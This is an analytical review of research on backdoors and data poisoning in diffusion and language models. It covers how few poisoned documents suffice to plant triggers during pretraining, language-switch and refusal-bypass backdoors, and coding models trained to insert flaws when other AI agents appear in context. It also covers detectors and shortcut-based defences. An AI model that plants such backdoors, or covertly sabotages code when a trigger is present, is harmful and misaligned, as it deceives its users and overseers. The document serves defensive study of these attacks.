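Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, found that attacks on the text encoder can also change how a model responds to prompts without the trigger. They used the Rickrolling attack to make a trigger character produce black-and-white pictures. The model then sometimes produced colour pictures for prompts that asked for black and white but didn't contain the trigger. This doesn't quite fit the view of a backdoor as a separate second task, which suggests that other behaviour should stay the same.

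One measure of how much the attack changed a prompt's vector $f(x)$ is $1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x), f_{\text{backdoored}}(x)\big)$. When the target was black-and-white pictures, the vectors of related prompts changed 9.4 times as much as those of neutral prompts. The ratio was 3.2 when the target was a blurry style and 1.5 when it was a dog. Average scores over general prompts can miss this damage because few of those prompts concern the target.

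Chen and Zhu attribute the loss of some intended behaviour to the attack's two goals, which pull triggered prompts towards the target while trying to hold clean prompts still, and so distort the space around the target. The behaviour was not displaced by an easier feature during training. They found the same ordering in a reproduction of Nightshade, an attack that uses mismatched pictures and captions, with 100 poisoned pictures of pets. Targeted prompts changed most, related prompts changed less, and neutral prompts hardly changed. Data-only poisoning can therefore spread to related concepts too, though this version added no visual pattern that could act as a shortcut.

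### The attack as a confounder

*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoors in terms of causal inference. It treats the attack $A$ as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate even if neither causes the other. The attack both puts the trigger into the input $X_T$ and sets the output $X_0$, giving the path $X_T \leftarrow A \rightarrow X_0$. The paper calls this path spurious, in contrast to the ordinary path $X_T \rightarrow X_0$ from noise to picture.

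The graph describes poisoned training data well, since the attacker chooses both the trigger and the picture that goes with it. It describes the trained model less well, because adding the trigger to an input of a backdoored model changes the output, no matter who adds it. The trigger has therefore become a cause of the output, whereas if confounding were the only link, adding it would have no effect.

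Guan and colleagues infer that small changes to an input should alter the output much less when the input contains the trigger. Their detector adds noise to the input, or random phrases to a prompt, and measures how similar the resulting images are. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.99 to 1.00 on average for models without prompts and 0.89 for models with prompts.

This good performance does not confirm the causal graph, because any model that maps many inputs to one picture would pass the same test, however it learned to do so. The supporting theorem adds little. It assumes that the variance of clean outputs exceeds that of triggered ones by at least $\rho^2$, the variance of the perturbed noise, and its conclusion is that the difference is at least 1 after perturbation. A lemma in the paper divides the variance of the outputs by $\rho^2$, so the conclusion is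 essentially the assumption divided by $\rho^2$. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the detector works less well when triggered pictures are as varied as clean ones.

### Tests and borrowed terms

The word "shortcut" has different meanings in this literature. Pan and colleagues use it for the link that a trigger creates between the training data and the target label. In the title *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), it means a quick way to plant a backdoor. Lin and colleagues planted one with six pictures. Guan and colleagues' "spurious path" is close to the idea of a shortcut, but their experiments test a detector. The same is true of the suppression Wang and colleagues propose.

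Only the controls by Pan and colleagues come close to testing the shortcut explanation. Changing the captions alone, keeping them correct, and discarding the largest errors each separate the trigger's effect from another factor, but none tests whether the trigger is easier to fit than the intended features. Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast range of captioned pictures and could probably draw a garbage truck before fine-tuning, so it was not equally familiar with the truck and the square when fine-tuning began.

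The models that Pan and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 would allow a fairer comparison. One could save the model after every epoch, generate pictures from the target caption, and record when the trigger and the animal each become recognisable. The clean-label version would be best for this test because its captions are correct and only the trigger is new. If the trigger appeared first and the animal then took longer to learn than in a model trained on clean data, that would be evidence of the competition seen in classifiers. If the animal took no longer, the trigger would be an easy feature that the generator learned without slowing its learning of other features.

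## Backdoors in language models that generate text

A language model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. A shortcut here would be a phrase that makes the following text easier to predict than the rest of the context does. Suppose an attacker inserts a rare phrase into an English document and replaces the next 300 tokens with German. If the model gives German a probability of 0.001 at that point, the switch adds 6.9 to the loss on the first German token. Once the model has learned that German follows the phrase, this added loss nearly disappears.

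After the switch to German, the trigger phrase reduces the loss very little, because the German already in the context predicts more German. If the loss is about 2.5 per token even when the model expects German, the passage's total loss is about 750, and the trigger removes less than 1% of it. To reduce the rest, the model must still learn German and follow the document's subject. A trigger therefore cannot remove the training signal for other features, much as a class label cannot for an image generator. At the switch itself, the trigger is the only feature that predicts German, since everything else in the context suggests more English. As with falsely labelled images, a model that didn't learn the trigger would have to memorise the poisoned documents.

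Some triggers only determine which part of the context the model uses. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, unless the prompt opens with a certain phrase. With the phrase, a successfully backdoored model adopts the wrong suggestion almost every time. Without it, about 88% of answers are correct. The phrase alone does not predict the answer, so the model still has to find the user's suggestion in the context.

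### Words as shortcuts in text classifiers

A text classifier reads a whole passage but predicts only a label, so relying on a single word can remove nearly all of the loss. If every film review that mentions a certain actor is positive, the classifier can label those reviews from the actor's name alone. A rare word that an attacker inserts and pairs with a label works the same way. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore adapts a defence against natural shortcuts to backdoors.

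They trained two classifiers together. One was a shallow model made from the first few layers of BERT, a language model often used for classification, and the other was the full-sized main model. If $b$ and $p$ are the probabilities that the shallow and main models give to each class, the training loss used the combination

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}(\log p + \beta \log b),$$

where $\beta$ sets the shallow model's influence. At test time they used the main model alone. The shallow model should fit the trigger first, which brings the combined loss on poisoned examples close to zero and leaves the main model with little to learn from them. The defence thus uses gradient starvation on purpose, between two models instead of two features.

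The table gives the share of triggered film reviews that each model put in the attacker's class. The researchers poisoned 5% of the training data for the first two triggers and 20% for the others.

| Training | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, no defence | 97.8% | 99.8% | 95.8% | 96.8% |
| Poisoned data, two models | 10.0% | 18.2% | 29.1% | 28.4% |
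| Clean data | 11.2% | 21.9% | 25.2% | 20.6% |

The defence brought most of the figures close to those of a model that had never seen the trigger. This supports the claim that triggers are easy to fit, since a model with limited capacity learned them, including a trigger that was only a grammatical pattern. Unlike natural shortcuts, poisoned examples have false labels, so Liu and colleagues also added methods for training on noisy labels, which mostly improved accuracy on clean text.

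With one of these additions, the defence also worked on Llama 2, a much larger model that normally generates text, but the researchers used the model only for classification. They write that the defence would need substantial adaptation for generative tasks. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) develops the idea further with a shortcut branch that captures the backdoor during training. The defender then prunes this branch.

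Most backdoor research on text uses false labels, and *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes attacks with correct labels as harder and underexplored. Those are the attacks in which a trigger has to compete with the intended features, so the claim that the trigger displaces those features has the least evidence for text.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

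The largest study of poisoning during pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for making good use of computing power. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. In total, they trained 72 models, with three random seeds for each setting.

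The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. They measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the output was noticeably garbled.

The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 or 500, it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, and the backdoor became effective at similar points in training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Anthropic cautions that the study covered simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours.

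Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German, by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. However, the model needed more of them when many fell in the same batch. The researchers suggest that the model must take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. In another test, four fully poisoned batches were enough, whether the model had previously seen 35,000 or 142,000 clean batches. Those four batches held about 4,100 samples but took only four steps, so neither the number of samples nor the number of steps needed can be constant by itself.

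Poisoning hardly affected ordinary abilities. On seven benchmarks, a backdoored Pythia model's accuracy was within 1 percentage point of the original's. This fits the narrower account of backdoors, in which a backdoor overrides the context only when the trigger is present.

### Whether the shortcut explanation predicts this

The result is fairly easy to explain if clean text contains no evidence for or against the link between the trigger and what follows it. In the earlier linear model of a backdoored classifier, the trigger's share of the score also depended on the number of poisoned images, not the number of clean ones. In Manoj and Blum's excess-capacity theorem, the number of poisoned examples required doesn't depend on the clean data either, but the bound grows with the model's capacity, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the same number for small and large models.

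But this reasoning requires only that the trigger is rare and that the model does not quickly forget it, not that the trigger is easier to fit than the intended features. The shortcut explanation is therefore consistent with the finding but does not specifically predict it. A more specific prediction would be that triggers that are harder to fit need more documents, but the study did not compare triggers by how hard they are to fit.

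Another prediction is that the number of poisoned documents needed might rise with scale when the text after the trigger is what the context already suggests. Larger and better-trained models should predict such text well from the context, which leaves less for the trigger to explain. In the gibberish and language-switch attacks, better prediction from context makes the switch less expected, so the trigger has more to explain.

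Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switch backdoor, and the largest model was trained on about 20 times as much clean text between poisoned documents as the smallest. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. These opposing effects could explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. Dilution seems to be weak, though, since a fourfold difference in clean data had little effect on models of the same size.

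Their fine-tuning experiments provide only limited evidence about competition. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present, and the backdoor's success rate barely changed as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But the added examples were harmless instructions. The examples that most directly oppose the backdoor are harmful requests paired with refusals, and their number always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The experiments therefore did not test whether many more refusals would have weakened the trigger.

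The share of poisoned data does matter for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining tokens without aiming to plant a backdoor. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed $C\varepsilon^a$, where $C$ and $a$ varied with model size and training time. The difference from backdoors makes sense if, without a trigger to separate them, poisoned and clean text pull the same predictions in different directions, so their proportions determine the outcome. With a trigger, the model can learn both behaviours and switch between them depending on whether the trigger is present.

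### Triggers the model has not seen

Some backdoors respond to inputs that did not appear in training. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) studies coding models that behave normally when working alone but insert flaws when the context implies that other AI agents are involved. The researchers trained one model on a narrow range of signs that other agents were involved and another on a broad range. They excluded five types of sign, such as other agents' messages in a log, from both training sets.

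On these unseen types, the broadly trained model inserted flaws at a rate of 0.976 by one automatic check and 0.66 by another. The narrowly trained model's rate was 0.185. In two replications, one with a different base model and one with a different random seed, the rate was 1.00 for unseen signs and 0.00 for a model working alone. The researchers conclude that the backdoor generalises beyond the signs used in training, but they note that the broad training set was also larger, so its variety may not explain the difference.

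This is a hard case for the shortcut explanation because the model cannot have fitted a surface feature that was absent from its training data. One could say that it fitted the concept of other agents. If many different phrases accompany the flawed code, every poisoned example reinforces the concept, but only a few reinforce each phrase. The linear argument that favours a shared patch over the details of individual images would then favour a shared concept over individual phrases. But this explanation works only if the pretrained model already represents the concept in an easily usable form, which nobody measured separately. It also predicts that varying the phrases should help when the amount of data is held fixed, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

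When there is only one trigger, a model may learn something much narrower. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a 2026 study of small add-on modules, used a citation of a numbered section in a technical standard as the trigger. The researchers expected the module to learn the general pattern of an authority followed by a section number, because a small module could store this more compactly than an exact sequence of eight tokens. They tried 42 different openings and found that the module responded to particular tokens instead, so training evidently does not always find the rule that seems simple to a person.

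An attack by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) challenges the first claim more directly. As Souly and colleagues describe it, the attack optimises training text so that a model learns responses to particular prompts without the corpus containing them. The training text therefore has no examples of the trigger followed by the response. It might instead contain faint features that change the model in the same way as those examples would, somewhat as adversarial perturbations can teach a classifier about classes that the pictures do not show. The term "added feature" would then have to cover much more than a phrase that predicts the next words.

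### Tests of learning speed and competition

Direct tests of the shortcut explanation on generative language models are hard to find. Evidence on learning speed comes mostly from work on defences. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) relies on an earlier finding, based on a comparison of frequency components, that language models learn the backdoor mapping faster than the clean one.

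*Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (2024) tracked code-generating models during fine-tuning. The models learned the trigger at a critical point in training, while the quality of their clean output stayed flat. Because they could already do the clean task, these results cannot show whether the trigger or the clean task is easier to learn from scratch.

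The same paper attributes trigger learning to very large gradients on poisoned tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the probability $p$ is $-1/p$, which grows without bound as $p$ approaches 0, but the gradient with respect to the raw score never exceeds 1 in size. Poisoned tokens therefore produce strong but bounded corrections, as false labels do in image classifiers.

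*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that backdoors that produced negative opinions worked better than those that produced positive ones. The researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to the two kinds of response, and they argue that the negative responses were easier to train because they were more likely to begin with. This suggests that how well a model learns a backdoor depends partly on how likely the target text already was, but these results do not compare the trigger with other features of the context.

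### The trigger's path through the model

More detailed evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of English–French models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes a model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved, the components that move information between positions in the text. They ran a model on a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output on real triggers, and measured how much more likely the switched language became. They used a similar test to find the heads that normally carry information about a text's language.

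Between three and six of the ten most important heads for each task were the same, depending on the model and language. Chance would give almost no overlap. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over existing language components. The causal evidence is uneven, because disabling the shared heads badly disrupted the prediction of German but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models.

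*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Early attention heads gather the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the prompt. In the middle layers, classifiers trained to recognise French mostly label the signal as English, but damaging that position at any layer stops the switch. The last layer turns the signal into French words. If the model carries the signal separately but produces French by its ordinary means, these results agree with the overlap that Lasnier and colleagues found.

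The model had also learned the trigger's three words but mostly ignored their order. The original order worked 98.9% of the time, four of the five other orders worked at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal worked 69.8% of the time. Training may never have penalised the other orders, so responding to the three words in almost any order was enough to fit the data.

Recognising the trigger and causing the switch to French also involved partly different features. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, with only a few active at once. Some features perfectly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. In one middle layer, removing selected features reduced the rate of switching to French by up to 79 percentage points, and activating a feature without the trigger produced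 French up to 95% of the time. Another type of autoencoder found equally accurate detectors in that layer, but activating them produced French only 2% of the time.

These interventions support the fourth claim, since changing the model's internal response to the trigger changes its behaviour. They provide much less evidence about the second and third. Linking a phrase to existing French components may well be easier than building new ones, but all three Gaperon studies examined finished models, and none measured when the trigger became effective relative to the model's other learning. Antoun and colleagues also tested Apertus, another model family, whose pretraining data contained 50 trigger conversations, each repeated twice. They found no reliable switching, which is at least consistent with the experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which 100 documents were not enough.
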